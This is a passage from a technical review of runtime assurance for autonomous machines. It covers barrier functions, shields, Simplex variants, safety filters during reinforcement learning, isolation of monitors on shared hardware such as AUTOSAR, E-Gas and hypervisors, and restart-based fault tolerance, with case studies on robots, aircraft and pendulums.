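The hard part is finding *h*. Distance to the wall doesn't work on its own because it changes at a rate of −v, whatever the current command is. The command therefore doesn't appear in the condition, and the program has nothing to adjust. High-order barrier functions deal with this by also constraining how quickly that rate changes. Alternatively, the guardrail can simulate the fallback controller in every period and calculate how a small change in the present command would shift each point on the simulated path. Each point then supplies one inequality. This method requires the fallback controller's output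 to vary smoothly with the state.

A safety layer also needs access to the right commands. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a small satellite on which a neural network chooses the direction to point in, and other software turns that direction into commands for the reaction wheels. A safety layer at the network's level can only switch controllers or change the target. It tends to intervene unnecessarily, and it cannot directly limit torque. Filtering requires access to the lower-level commands, which may belong to a different supplier's software.

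### When no command satisfies the condition

In the wall example, full braking satisfies the barrier condition from every state in the safe set, so the program always has a solution inside the set. It may have none if a disturbance or model error carries the machine outside. For example, at 8 metres from the wall and 5 metres per second, *h* is −9. With γ = 1, the condition then requires a command of −1.9 or lower, but the brakes can supply only −1.

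When no permitted command meets the safety condition, the usual response is to pass control to a fallback controller. Another is to add a *slack variable*, which lets the program violate the condition but penalises it for doing so. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses one for teams of robots that control their acceleration, because such a robot can already be moving towards an obstacle when no permitted acceleration meets the condition. The program adds a penalty of κs²/2 to the objective it minimises, where *s* is the size of the violation and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

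The slack variable ensures that the program always returns a command, but it does not make an unsafe state safe. The command also depends on κ. For the vehicle at 8 metres and 5 metres per second, a κ of 0.01 produces braking at only 0.45 of full strength, because the optimiser's request for full thrust still counts in the objective. The vehicle brakes fully only if κ is above about 0.022.

### Shields for discrete states

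Barrier functions need a state that varies continuously, but some controllers work with separate states, such as the squares of a grid or the modes of a machine. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, says that a program can compute a shield for such controllers automatically from a model of the machine and its safety rules, using methods from model checking and game theory.

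A grid version of the wall example shows how this works. The vehicle's distance is a whole number of squares, and its speed is a whole number of squares per turn. Each turn, the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it the same or raises it by one, and the vehicle then moves one turn at the new speed. It must not pass square 0.

The program starts with every state on the near side of the wall and deletes those in which every action would take the vehicle past it. At distance 0 and speed 2, for example, even braking moves the vehicle one square too far. The program then deletes every state in which all actions lead past the wall or into a deleted state. At distance 2 and speed 3, braking leads to the deleted state at distance 0 and speed 2, and the other actions take the vehicle past the wall, so the program deletes this state too. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to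 delete. The remaining states form the safe set, and for each one the shield stores the actions that keep the vehicle in the set. At distance 3 and speed 2, the vehicle may brake or hold its speed but may not accelerate.

The program uses game theory when the surroundings can also act. It treats them as an opponent and keeps a state only if some action is safe whatever they do in response. Once the table is complete, a *preemptive* shield removes the unsafe actions before the optimiser chooses, while a *post-posed* shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. With either shield, the optimiser can still choose any safe action.

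Like the grids described earlier, the table soon becomes too large as variables are added. Phan and colleagues note that such shields need a finite number of states and actions. To use one on a continuous machine, engineers must divide its states into cells and show that the cells represent the machine's motion faithfully.

### Proving more states safe during operation

Maderbacher and colleagues address a different problem, that a switching monitor often intervenes only because proofs made in advance cover too little of the safe set. In their design, when the optimiser is about to leave the proven region, the monitor tries to prove that the fallback controller could also recover from the states just outside it. If the proof succeeds, the monitor adds those states to the region and leaves the optimiser in control.

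They tested this on a simulated racing car whose fallback controller steers to the middle of the track and stops. The first proof took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Each extension of the region took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. The monitor needed many extensions on the first lap but settled at around 40 per lap, because the car kept returning to almost the same states. If a computer is too slow to complete a proof within the control period, the fallback controller can drive while the proof runs in the background.

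Each attempt covers a box around the predicted state. With the smallest boxes tested, the monitor extended the region 2,945 times and used the fallback controller 123 times. With boxes four times as wide, it extended the region only 803 times but used the fallback controller 268 times, because a proof that covers more states is more likely to fail.

### Black-Box Simplex

All these designs still rely on something that engineers have to get right beforehand, whether a fallback controller, a barrier function or a table. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, point out that barrier functions are hard to construct and that a guardrail's optimisation can fail in the middle of a task. Their architecture admits a command only if a checked sequence of recovery commands is ready to follow it. It builds on the stored manoeuvre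 described earlier, and it works like this in each period:

1. The optimiser proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller adds a series of recovery commands to it, forming a candidate sequence.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the machine obeys every rule throughout and can then repeat the last command forever without breaking one.
4. If the monitor accepts the candidate, it stores it in place of the old sequence. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
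5. The motors receive the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command from the store unless it is the only one left.

In the earlier example of coasting from 8 metres at 3.5 metres per second, the monitor would store one period of coasting, seven of full braking and then zero thrust. If the fallback controller crashes or proposes nonsense after the first period, the seven braking commands are still stored, and the vehicle stops in time.

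The safety proof is by induction. The machine must begin with a safe sequence, such as staying parked if it is a parked vehicle. The monitor replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one, and the remainder of a safe sequence is also safe. If the monitor and its model are correct, the machine therefore stays safe whatever the optimiser and the fallback controller do. This means the fallback controller needs no verification.

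A monitor that rejected every candidate would also satisfy this proof, but the optimiser would never act. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. The optimiser keeps control throughout if every command it proposes leaves a way to recover, the fallback controller always finds a recovery when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. No practical fallback controller always finds a recovery, and a poor one reduces performance.

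In their first case study, simulated robots start on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers use numerical optimisation, which the team made unreliable by limiting the number of iterations. With seven robots, the fallback controller produced a sequence at the eleventh step in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored sequence kept the robots apart. In a demonstration with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals, but every robot still reached its target, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units.

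Repeated runs went less well. Whenever one pair of robots was in danger, the monitor switched the whole team to the stored sequence, which sent every robot outwards. With many robots this happened again and again, and hardly any of them arrived. *Command blending* switches robots one at a time until the combined sequence is safe, and leaves the others under the optimiser's control. Over 20 runs for each team size, it greatly increased the average share of robots that reached their targets:

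| Robots | Whole team switches | Command blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

The second case study concerns simulated F-16s that fly towards one another from points around a large circle. The fallback controller consists of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. Used alone with three aircraft, the networks let two come within 175 feet, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With the monitor in place and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

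The monitor also prevented needless manoeuvres. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest approach was 1,600 feet, and the aircraft stayed nearer to their direct routes.

A margin of half a foot is possible only because the monitor's model and the simulated aircraft follow the same equations. It is also unclear whether the monitor can check the aircraft fast enough. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, one processor simulating all 15 in turn could cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second control period, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If a check doesn't finish in time, the aircraft stay safe on the stored sequence, but the optimiser loses control. Checking the robots was much faster, taking about 2 milliseconds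 for seven of them even when the monitor allowed for sensor errors or disturbances.

### Neural Simplex

Black-Box Simplex returns control to the optimiser as soon as the monitor accepts a new sequence, but the optimiser can then repeat its mistake. In the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues, the optimiser is a neural network that learns from each takeover. While the fallback controller is in control, the network keeps proposing commands. The software doesn't send these to the motors, but simulates each one for one period and scores it. A command gets a large penalty if the fallback controller could not recover from it, and otherwise gets a score for performance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to earn higher scores.

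The monitor gives control back to the network when simulation shows that the network would not trigger another takeover soon. A simpler rule, which the team used for a rover, is to wait until the machine is well clear of danger. The fallback controller and the monitor do not change during retraining, so a network that learned the wrong behaviour would cause more takeovers but no accidents.

The simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The monitor took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its safety layer from 1,000 starting positions. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because they were not concentrated on the situations where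 the network had failed.

After 50,000 updates, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in only 43 runs, but it ran out of time in 50, up from 35 at the start. The obstacles also stayed in the same places during training and testing, which made the task easier than driving somewhere new.

Their other example is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can withdraw insulin after an overdose, so the fallback controller turns the pump off. The team deliberately undertrained the network. The monitor took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the monitor, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained network did so in none.

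### Training behind a guardrail

A safety layer protects the machine while an optimiser learns to control it, but it also hides the consequences of bad commands. If the optimiser requests full thrust towards a wall and the safety layer brakes instead, the machine doesn't crash, and the learning algorithm may rate full thrust as a good choice.

Phan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an inverted pendulum. In one training setup, the software replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, it penalised the network for the unrecoverable command and then ended the run safely. After a million training steps, they tested both networks without correction. The first network produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, typically within about 15 steps, while the second produced none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Two different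 learning algorithms gave the same result.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 optimisers in a much larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They varied the task, the learning algorithm, the type of safety layer and what the learner was told about each correction, and ran each combination with ten random seeds. They then tested the optimisers with the safety layer on and off. They conclude that training with a safety layer always carries a risk of dependence, and that a switch with a safe set defined in advance disturbs learning least. They also tried to reproduce earlier claims for safe learning methods. Some of the original comparisons had given those methods easier starting positions or more careful tuning, and correcting for this removed almost all of the reported improvements.

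Newer work explains more clearly how dependence arises. Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots to share a space without colliding, using a guardrail based on barrier functions. When they removed the guardrail from a policy trained with a standard algorithm, it collided in 98 per cent of episodes. They identify two causes. The guardrail turns many requests into the same safe command, so the algorithm overrates the unsafe requests. It also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy never learns to escape them.

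One remedy is to add a penalty during training. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a guardrail with a reward based on the barrier condition. When the guardrail was removed, policies trained with it alone performed markedly worse, while those trained with both could still reach their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues found this approach insufficient for teams of robots, which collided in up to 44 per cent of episodes when they could sense only their surroundings. Their own method trains the policy on the commands that the robots actually carried out. It also generates artificial near-collisions, uses the guardrail to find the right response to each, and trains the policy to imitate that response.

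The resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with the same limited sensing and no guardrail. By the reasoning used earlier for flight hours, this is consistent with a collision rate of up to about one in 600 episodes. Policies that could sense the whole scene did worse, colliding in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the most crowded setting. A policy trained with three robots worked unchanged with up to eight, and policies of this kind also flew up to five small quadrotors.

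Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm an imperfect imitation can do when the policy sets each robot's velocity directly. If the policy breaks the barrier condition by at most ν, then *h* never falls below −ν/γ, however long the robots run. A safety margin larger than ν/γ therefore prevents collisions. But ν is hard to determine, because it has to hold in every situation the robots actually meet.

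The aim is to remove the guardrail because it takes a lot of computation for a team of robots. It needs every robot's position and proposed command, and for 20 robots each solution took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the control period. The policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

On a single machine, the safety filter can usually stay in place after training, so it matters less if the policy depends on it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter need not limit a policy's final performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy experiences the filter's interventions and learns to avoid unnecessary ones.

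Even so, a dependent optimiser leaves the guardrail as the only protection. If the guardrail fails, a policy that collides in 98 per cent of episodes on its own will soon cause an accident. A policy that is safe by itself would give the engineers time to notice the failure. But if the policy learned its responses from the guardrail, it will have learned the guardrail's mistakes too, so it is not a fully independent second layer.

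## What stops the optimiser from disturbing the monitor on a shared computer?

The designs so far assume that the monitor runs on time, that its data stay intact and that its decisions reach the motors. On many machines the optimiser runs on the same chip as the monitor, because a second computer adds weight, wiring and cost. A bug in the optimiser can then disable the monitor without producing a dangerous command. On Crenshaw's pendulum, one stray write to memory could change the number that marks the inner envelope, and the monitor would keep approving commands after it should have taken over.

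*Freedom from interference* means that a fault in less critical software cannot make more critical software fail. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. When software of different grades shares a controller, manufacturers can either develop all of it to the highest of those grades or show that the lower-grade software cannot interfere with the rest. Because the optimiser is unverified, they must show that it cannot interfere with the monitor.

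### Five routes of interference

AUTOSAR (2024), an industry partnership that standardises the software platform of car controllers, works from ISO 26262's list of faults in memory, timing, execution and the exchange of information. Shared hardware adds further routes. On the pendulum, the main ones would look like this:

| Route | What could happen | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten memory | The optimiser changes the monitor's copy of the envelope | Memory protection |
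| Stolen processor time | The optimiser loops forever and the monitor never runs | Time budgets or fixed time slots |
| Corrupted messages | The monitor takes an old sensor reading for a new one | End-to-end message checks |
| Shared cache and memory bandwidth | The optimiser's memory traffic makes the monitor late | Cache partitioning and bandwidth reservation |
| Direct access to actuators | The optimiser sends a command straight to the motor | Exclusive device ownership |

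Memory protection relies on hardware. A *memory protection unit* compares each access with a list of the addresses that the running program may read, write or execute. If the list doesn't permit an access, the unit blocks it and alerts the operating system. Only code running in the processor's privileged mode can change the list.

AUTOSAR points out two gaps in this protection. The first is that a unit built into one core does not check memory accesses by other cores or by DMA controllers, which copy data to and from memory without involving the processor. An optimiser that cannot write to the monitor's memory itself might still get a DMA controller to do it. An IOMMU, a similar unit that checks accesses by devices, can prevent this. The second gap is that software in a trusted partition may run with these checks switched off, so engineers have to be careful about what they put there.

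AUTOSAR's operating system limits how long each task can run, how long it can hold shared resources, and how soon it can be activated again. These limits protect processor time better than an alarm for missed deadlines, because the late task is often not the one at fault. Suppose the monitor needs 1 millisecond in every 5, and the optimiser, which should take 3, runs for 4.5. The monitor finishes late and triggers the alarm, even though the optimiser caused the delay. With a running-time limit, a timer interrupt stops the optimiser after 3 milliseconds, and the monitor runs on time.

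A *watchdog manager* checks for programs that run incorrectly or not at all. Engineers place checkpoints in the code, and the manager tests whether the program reaches them often enough, quickly enough and in the right order. It measures the time between two checkpoints only when the program reaches the second, so this test alone misses a program that hangs between them. The manager can catch the hang by counting, at regular intervals, the checkpoints the program has reached. If a failure persists, the manager can stop signalling a hardware timer, which then resets the chip.

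Messages need their own protection because they pass through drivers, buffers and network hardware that may be faulty. The sender adds a checksum, which reveals altered data, and a counter, which reveals lost or repeated messages. The sender and receiver also share an identity number for each type of message, which reveals misdirected messages. If nothing arrives in time, the receiver treats this as a fault.

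These checks can miss a misdirected message if the checksum is short. In one AUTOSAR format, the sender uses a 16-bit identity number to calculate an 8-bit checksum but does not transmit the number itself. There are 65,536 identity numbers and only 256 checksums, so a misdirected message can pass by coincidence. Designers can rule this out by using no more than 255 identity numbers. A later format transmits the identity number and has a 32-bit checksum. No format tests whether a command is sensible, so a dangerous command that arrives intact passes every check, and only the monitor or a guardrail can stop it.

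Programs on different cores can also slow each other down without touching each other's data. Cores often share a *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A neural-network optimiser moves large amounts of data through the cache and pushes the monitor's data out. The monitor then fetches its data from main memory, where its requests wait behind the optimiser's, so its answer is still correct but comes late. Cache partitioning reserves part of the cache for the monitor, and bandwidth reservation limits how much memory traffic the optimiser can generate in each short interval.

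The optimiser could bypass the monitor most directly by writing to the motor's port. AUTOSAR keeps application software from accessing devices directly and warns that such access can make a system unsafe. Even reading from a device can do harm, because on some devices a read acknowledges an interrupt. Giving only the trusted part access to the port prevents this, since the optimiser can then only send requests. Formal safety arguments depend on the actuators having no other access path.

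### The E-Gas concept

Carmakers faced this problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with electronics. They adopted *E-Gas*, a monitoring concept named after the German term for an electronic accelerator. According to Texas Instruments (2023), it comes from a working group of the German car industry association, and engineers can use it for much more than engines. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, date its use in drive-by-wire systems to the 1990s.

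The concept divides the work into three levels:

1. The **function level** reads the pedal and controls the engine.
2. The **function monitoring level** uses a small set of inputs to check the first level. It can calculate how much torque the pedal position permits, for example, and cut the power if the engine is producing more.
3. The **controller monitoring level** checks that the processor running the other two is working, with the help of a separate device.

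*E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) lists four safety goals. Preventing unintended acceleration is rated ASIL B. The other three, preventing missing acceleration, unintended deceleration and missing deceleration, require only ordinary quality management. The controller can therefore reduce engine power when in doubt, which is a much simpler fallback than balancing a pendulum.

The separate device is necessary because the first two levels may share a processor, and a fault in it could make both fail. Self-tests help, but AUTOSAR notes that a core cannot reliably report its own faults, because the faulty core has to process the report.

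*Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) describes a watchdog chip that could do this job. The chip sends the processor questions and opens an emergency switch if an answer is wrong, too early or too late. This switch is separate from the processor's normal control of the actuator. The chip also checks that signals arrive from set points in the program within fixed time windows, so it can also detect a processor that still answers questions but has stopped running the control program.

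Watchdogs generally need their own clock and power supply, according to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023). If the watchdog shared the processor's clock and that clock ran at half speed, both would slow down and the watchdog would accept late answers as on time.

The monitoring level also needs its own access to the inputs. In the AUTOSAR version of E-Gas, a special driver gives the monitoring software the raw sensor values, so it does not have to rely on values that the function level has processed. The monitoring software can also use this driver to test the path that shuts off the throttle and fuel injectors.

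Chips with several processing units can provide some of this separation in one package. Texas Instruments describes a microcontroller on which one unit runs the function and another monitors it, but the third level of the three-level concept is still left to an external device. Großmann and colleagues considered whether safety-certified multi-core chips could replace the concept altogether. The dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars was also partly about whether the monitoring was independent.

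### Partitions, separation kernels and hypervisors

An engine controller runs small programs written for its microcontroller, but neural networks usually depend on large software libraries that run under Linux. Engineers therefore have to decide how much system software the optimiser and the monitor should share.

AUTOSAR can put the optimiser and the monitor in different partitions under a single operating system, but both still depend on that operating system, its drivers and its communication software, which typically all sit in one trusted partition. A bug in a network driver could therefore still disturb the monitor. The standard does not specify partitions between pieces of this basic software, even when they come from different suppliers and have different safety grades. Every switch between partitions also takes processor time.

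A *separation kernel* reduces the shared software to a minimum. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) describes one that provides as few services as possible, gives each partition a fixed share of memory and processor time, and allows communication only through channels that the designer has declared. Such a kernel can be small enough to verify by mathematical proof.

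The avionics standard ARINC 653 adds a fixed timetable. Suppose a 20-millisecond cycle gives the monitor the first 2 milliseconds and the optimiser the other 18. If the optimiser hangs, it wastes only its own slot. But the monitor cannot use the optimiser's slot, even in an emergency, so it cannot detect a danger until its own next slot. The cycle length therefore sets a lower limit on *T* in the wall formula, and with a longer cycle the monitor must take over sooner.

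Safety standards mainly address one partition changing another's data or taking its processor time. DO-178C requires protection against writing to another partition's memory but not necessarily against reading it. For security, a partition should also be unable to detect from timing whether another is active.

A *hypervisor* divides one computer into *virtual machines*, each with its own operating system. The optimiser can have a complete Linux system while the monitor runs under a small real-time one. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, while a type-2 hypervisor runs on an ordinary operating system, so the monitor depends on that system too. Some separation kernels also work as hypervisors.

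*Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Cinque, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes static hypervisors, which assign cores, memory and devices in advance, from dynamic ones, which share them out during operation. Static designs are common in safety-critical machines because they are usually smaller, easier to certify and less vulnerable to configuration mistakes. Containers are lighter than virtual machines, but all the containers on a computer share one operating system kernel. Adding a hypervisor or containers can invalidate an earlier analysis of how long the software takes to run, so engineers may have to repeat it.

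### What isolation does to timing

Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Jiao*, measured the effect of partitioning on a six-joint industrial robot arm whose controller should send commands every millisecond. In the first setup, the controller shared a four-core ARM chip with camera processing and other ordinary work. In the second, a static hypervisor called Jailhouse gave the controller its own partition, and the team replayed the same workload. They recorded about 1.2 million network messages over ten minutes in each setup.

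| Deviation from the normal control cycle | Shared | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| 99 per cent of cycles were within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Worst case | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | 0% |
| Missed cycles | 0 | 0 |

Isolation made the timing much steadier, which helps several joints move together. But the controller missed no cycles with or without isolation, so the experiment does not show that isolation prevented a failure. The experiment also used a normal workload, whereas a program written to flood the memory system would have been a harder test and closer to what a faulty optimiser might do.

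Jiao also has a small, separate safety partition, which owns the lines that enable the motors, apply the brakes and trigger an emergency stop. It checks that the controller is still sending regular signals and keeping its commands within set limits. If it stops the robot, an operator has to acknowledge the fault before the robot can move again.

Yen and colleagues also worry about people who adjust a robot after it leaves the factory. Someone tuning the motor gains or force limits can make it unsafe through a legitimate channel, without breaking any partition. In Jiao, software checks each new setting against declared bounds and applies it in full or not at all. Messages between partitions carry a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp. The team has not yet injected faults to measure how many errors these checks catch.

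### A neural network and its monitor on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a complete Simplex system on a single chip. The first machine it controlled was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely from the arm's end. A hypervisor called CLARE divided the chip into two virtual machines. One had three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, and ran Linux and the neural network. The other had one core and 256 megabytes, and ran a real-time operating system called Erika3, the monitor, the fallback controller and all the code that accessed the sensors or motor. CLARE also supports cache partitioning and bandwidth reservation.

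In each 4-millisecond control period, the real-time side read the angles, sent the pendulum's state to Linux, computed the fallback controller's command and collected the network's. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and chose which command the motor would receive. It switched to the fallback controller when the state left a Lyapunov ellipsoid, or when Linux failed to deliver a fresh command, for example because the network answered late.

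The monitor decided whether to switch by calculating an instability index, which is 0 at the balance point and 1 on the edge of the ellipsoid. After a takeover, the network could not regain control until the index fell below 0.1. In one test, a push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again.

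Over 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the real-time side to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest answer arrived only 24 microseconds before the end of the control period, so a slightly slower one could miss the deadline. The trusted part took at most 0.4 microseconds to calculate the index.

The stability argument requires a probe step, but Nesti and colleagues checked only the pendulum's current state, so one wrong command could put the pendulum beyond recovery. They say they left the step out because the system had little time and computing power to spare and because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments, but say designers should take it into account.

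The first reason is weak because, by the team's own figures, predicting one step of a linear model with four state variables takes about as many multiplications as calculating the index. The second is more persuasive. The team simulated states along the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and the fallback controller handled every state they tested. But they did not calculate how far one bad command could push the pendulum, so its safety depends partly on these sampled tests, which they acknowledge give no absolute guarantee.

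The second machine was a four-wheeled rover driving along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Here the monitor ran under Linux too, in a stripped-down version without internet access. The team chose Linux because the laser scanner and motors came with drivers for it. The trusted part was therefore much larger, as it included Linux, the ROS 2 robotics framework and software from the device makers.

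The hypervisor gave each virtual machine its own Ethernet and USB ports. The monitor's virtual machine had the scanner and the motors, and the network's had the camera and the internet connection. The monitor used the scanner's distance readings straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety layer limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person intervened. The two speed limits act as a guardrail, and the stop is a latched fallback.

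The team tested the layer in three ways:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. It stopped without a collision.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond control period.
- They simulated an attack over the internet by doubling the speeds that the network requested. The safety layer slowed the rover where necessary, and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

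The simulated attack tested the speed limits more than the isolation, because the doubled commands reached the monitor through the normal channel and nobody tried to break out of the network's virtual machine. The attack also undermined the team's reason for shrinking the safety zones at the sides. Full-sized zones would have caused constant false alarms in a corridor 2 metres wide, and the team justified smaller ones by noting that the network could not request more than 1 metre per second. That limit was part of the optimiser, and the attack removed it. The rover did not crash, but one successful run does not show that the smaller zones are safe at the higher speed.

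The hypervisor itself added little delay. On the rover, a small message travelled from one virtual machine to the other and back within 10 microseconds in more than 99 per cent of trials. The pendulum's round trip took much longer, probably mostly because of Linux and the neural network software. The bigger drawback was the engineering time required. The team had to divide devices and ports between the two sides, adjust the number of cores by trial and error, and rework the communication software several times.

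### A separate computer for the monitor

Some faults can cross any partition on a shared chip. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, point out that the cores on most commercial multi-core chips share too much hardware for strong fault isolation. For example, a fault in highly privileged software on one core could change the power or clock settings of the whole chip. They conclude that full independence requires two separate boards.

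Early Simplex designs ran the optimiser, monitor and fallback controller as programs on the same operating system. They could handle a bad command but not an operating system crash. *System-Level Simplex* moves the monitor and fallback controller to dedicated hardware, often an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The fallback controller then keeps running even if the optimiser's computer crashes.

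*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended this design to deliberate attacks. It was a response to Stuxnet, malicious software that reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors outside their safe range while showing the operators normal readings. In the prototype, an ordinary Linux computer balanced an inverted pendulum 50 times a second. All its sensor readings and motor commands passed through an FPGA, which held the monitor and the fallback controller. Even an attacker with full control of the Linux computer could only send requests to the FPGA.

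The FPGA also timed the control program, which signalled when it started and finished. After a few warm-up runs, the program nearly always took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a band about 0.6 microseconds wide. If malicious code made the program run faster or slower than this, the FPGA handed control to the fallback controller, even if the pendulum was still upright. The computer also kept sending signals while it was idle, and the FPGA monitored these to stop an attacker from running code between control periods. If an attacker imitated the timing perfectly, the ordinary Simplex check on the pendulum's state would still apply.

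Such a narrow band requires a very predictable program. Mohan and colleagues turned off interrupts while the controller ran and shut down the neighbouring core to keep it from disturbing the shared cache. The method would not suit the neural network on the Furuta pendulum, because the network's round trip varied by about 3.7 milliseconds, roughly 6,000 times the width of the band.

### Restarting the whole computer

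A cheap machine may have room for only one processor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes how such a machine can recover if its operating system crashes. The whole computer restarts and loads a fresh copy of its software from memory that no program can change.

In each control period, the fallback controller runs first and puts its command in the motor's buffer. The optimiser runs next, and the monitor runs last. The monitor replaces the command in the buffer with the optimiser's command only if the optimiser's command is safe. If the optimiser or the monitor crashes, the fallback controller's command is already in the buffer.

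Each safety-critical program records when it finishes. A checking program reads these records and resets a hardware timer if every program finished on time. If one is late, the checking program lets the timer expire, which restarts the computer. The timer also expires if the operating system crashes and the checking program never runs.

A restart also loses time because unfinished work has to begin again. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks, which need 1 unit of time in every 3, 2 in every 8 and 4 in every 22. The processor can normally finish them all on time. But if it restarts just before time 10, all three are unfinished, and the third misses its deadline at time 22. This happens even if the restart is instantaneous, so engineers have to leave spare processor time for repeated work.

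The machine keeps moving during the restart, and no program can correct it. Jagtap and colleagues assume that the motors hold their last command until the computer is running again. The monitor therefore accepts a command only if it meets three conditions:

- The fallback controller could still keep the machine safe after one control period.
- It could also do so if the machine followed the same command for one control period plus a complete restart.
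- The machine would break no safety rule during that time.

The fallback controller's own commands have to meet the same conditions. The longer the restart takes, the fewer states allow such a command, and for some machines no state does. A normal restart took seconds on the team's circuit board, but they reduced this to less than 250 milliseconds by changing the start-up software. Each command then had to be safe for 300 milliseconds, to cover the restart and one control period of 50 milliseconds.

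In the wall example, a 50-millisecond control period gives a speed threshold of 3.90 metres per second at 8 metres from the wall. If the vehicle may have to hold full thrust for 300 milliseconds, the threshold falls to 3.42 metres per second. If a restart takes five seconds, the monitor cannot allow full thrust even from a standstill, because the vehicle would travel 12.5 metres before the computer was ready.

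Jagtap and colleagues tested the design on a simulated pendulum and a tabletop model helicopter. They injected faults into the control programs and the operating system, and both machines stayed safe. But the pendulum was an easy case. Assuming normal gravity, its equations describe a weight on a rod about ten metres long, which falls slowly. A small lean grows by at most about a third in 300 milliseconds without correction, whereas on a half-metre rod it could almost quadruple.

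Restarting is less urgent when the monitor and fallback controller have their own hardware or virtual machine, because they can control the physical machine while the optimiser's side restarts. CLARE can shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted copy. AUTOSAR has dropped the option of restarting a single partition. Its watchdog manager can trigger error handling in the failed component or reset the whole microcontroller.

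Both single-processor designs also assume that a fault can stop the monitor or fallback controller from producing a command but cannot make it produce a wrong one. A stray write could alter the fallback controller's numbers and cause a wrong command. The timer would not detect this, because the program would still finish on time. Restarting therefore does not replace memory protection. Both designs also assume that the computer runs properly for a while after each restart. If the same input crashed the operating system every time, the computer would keep restarting while the machine moved without control.

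## How is the trusted part itself verified?

Runtime assurance spares engineers from verifying the optimiser, but they still have to verify the trusted part. For a Simplex design, their *proof obligations* are:

1. The fallback controller keeps the machine in the safe set. In the wall example, full braking must stop the vehicle from every state in which v ≤ √(2d).
2. The monitor switches early enough. Whatever the optimiser commands between two checks, the vehicle must still be in the safe set when the fallback controller takes over.
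3. The switch meets its deadline. If the calculation assumes a check every half second, the computer must complete one every half second, even while the optimiser misbehaves.
4. The code does what the model says. A correct speed limit is useless if a typing error makes the program compare the speed with √(3d).

Black-Box Simplex replaces the first obligation with checks during operation, so more depends on the monitor's code and on how fast it runs.

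### Barrier certificates

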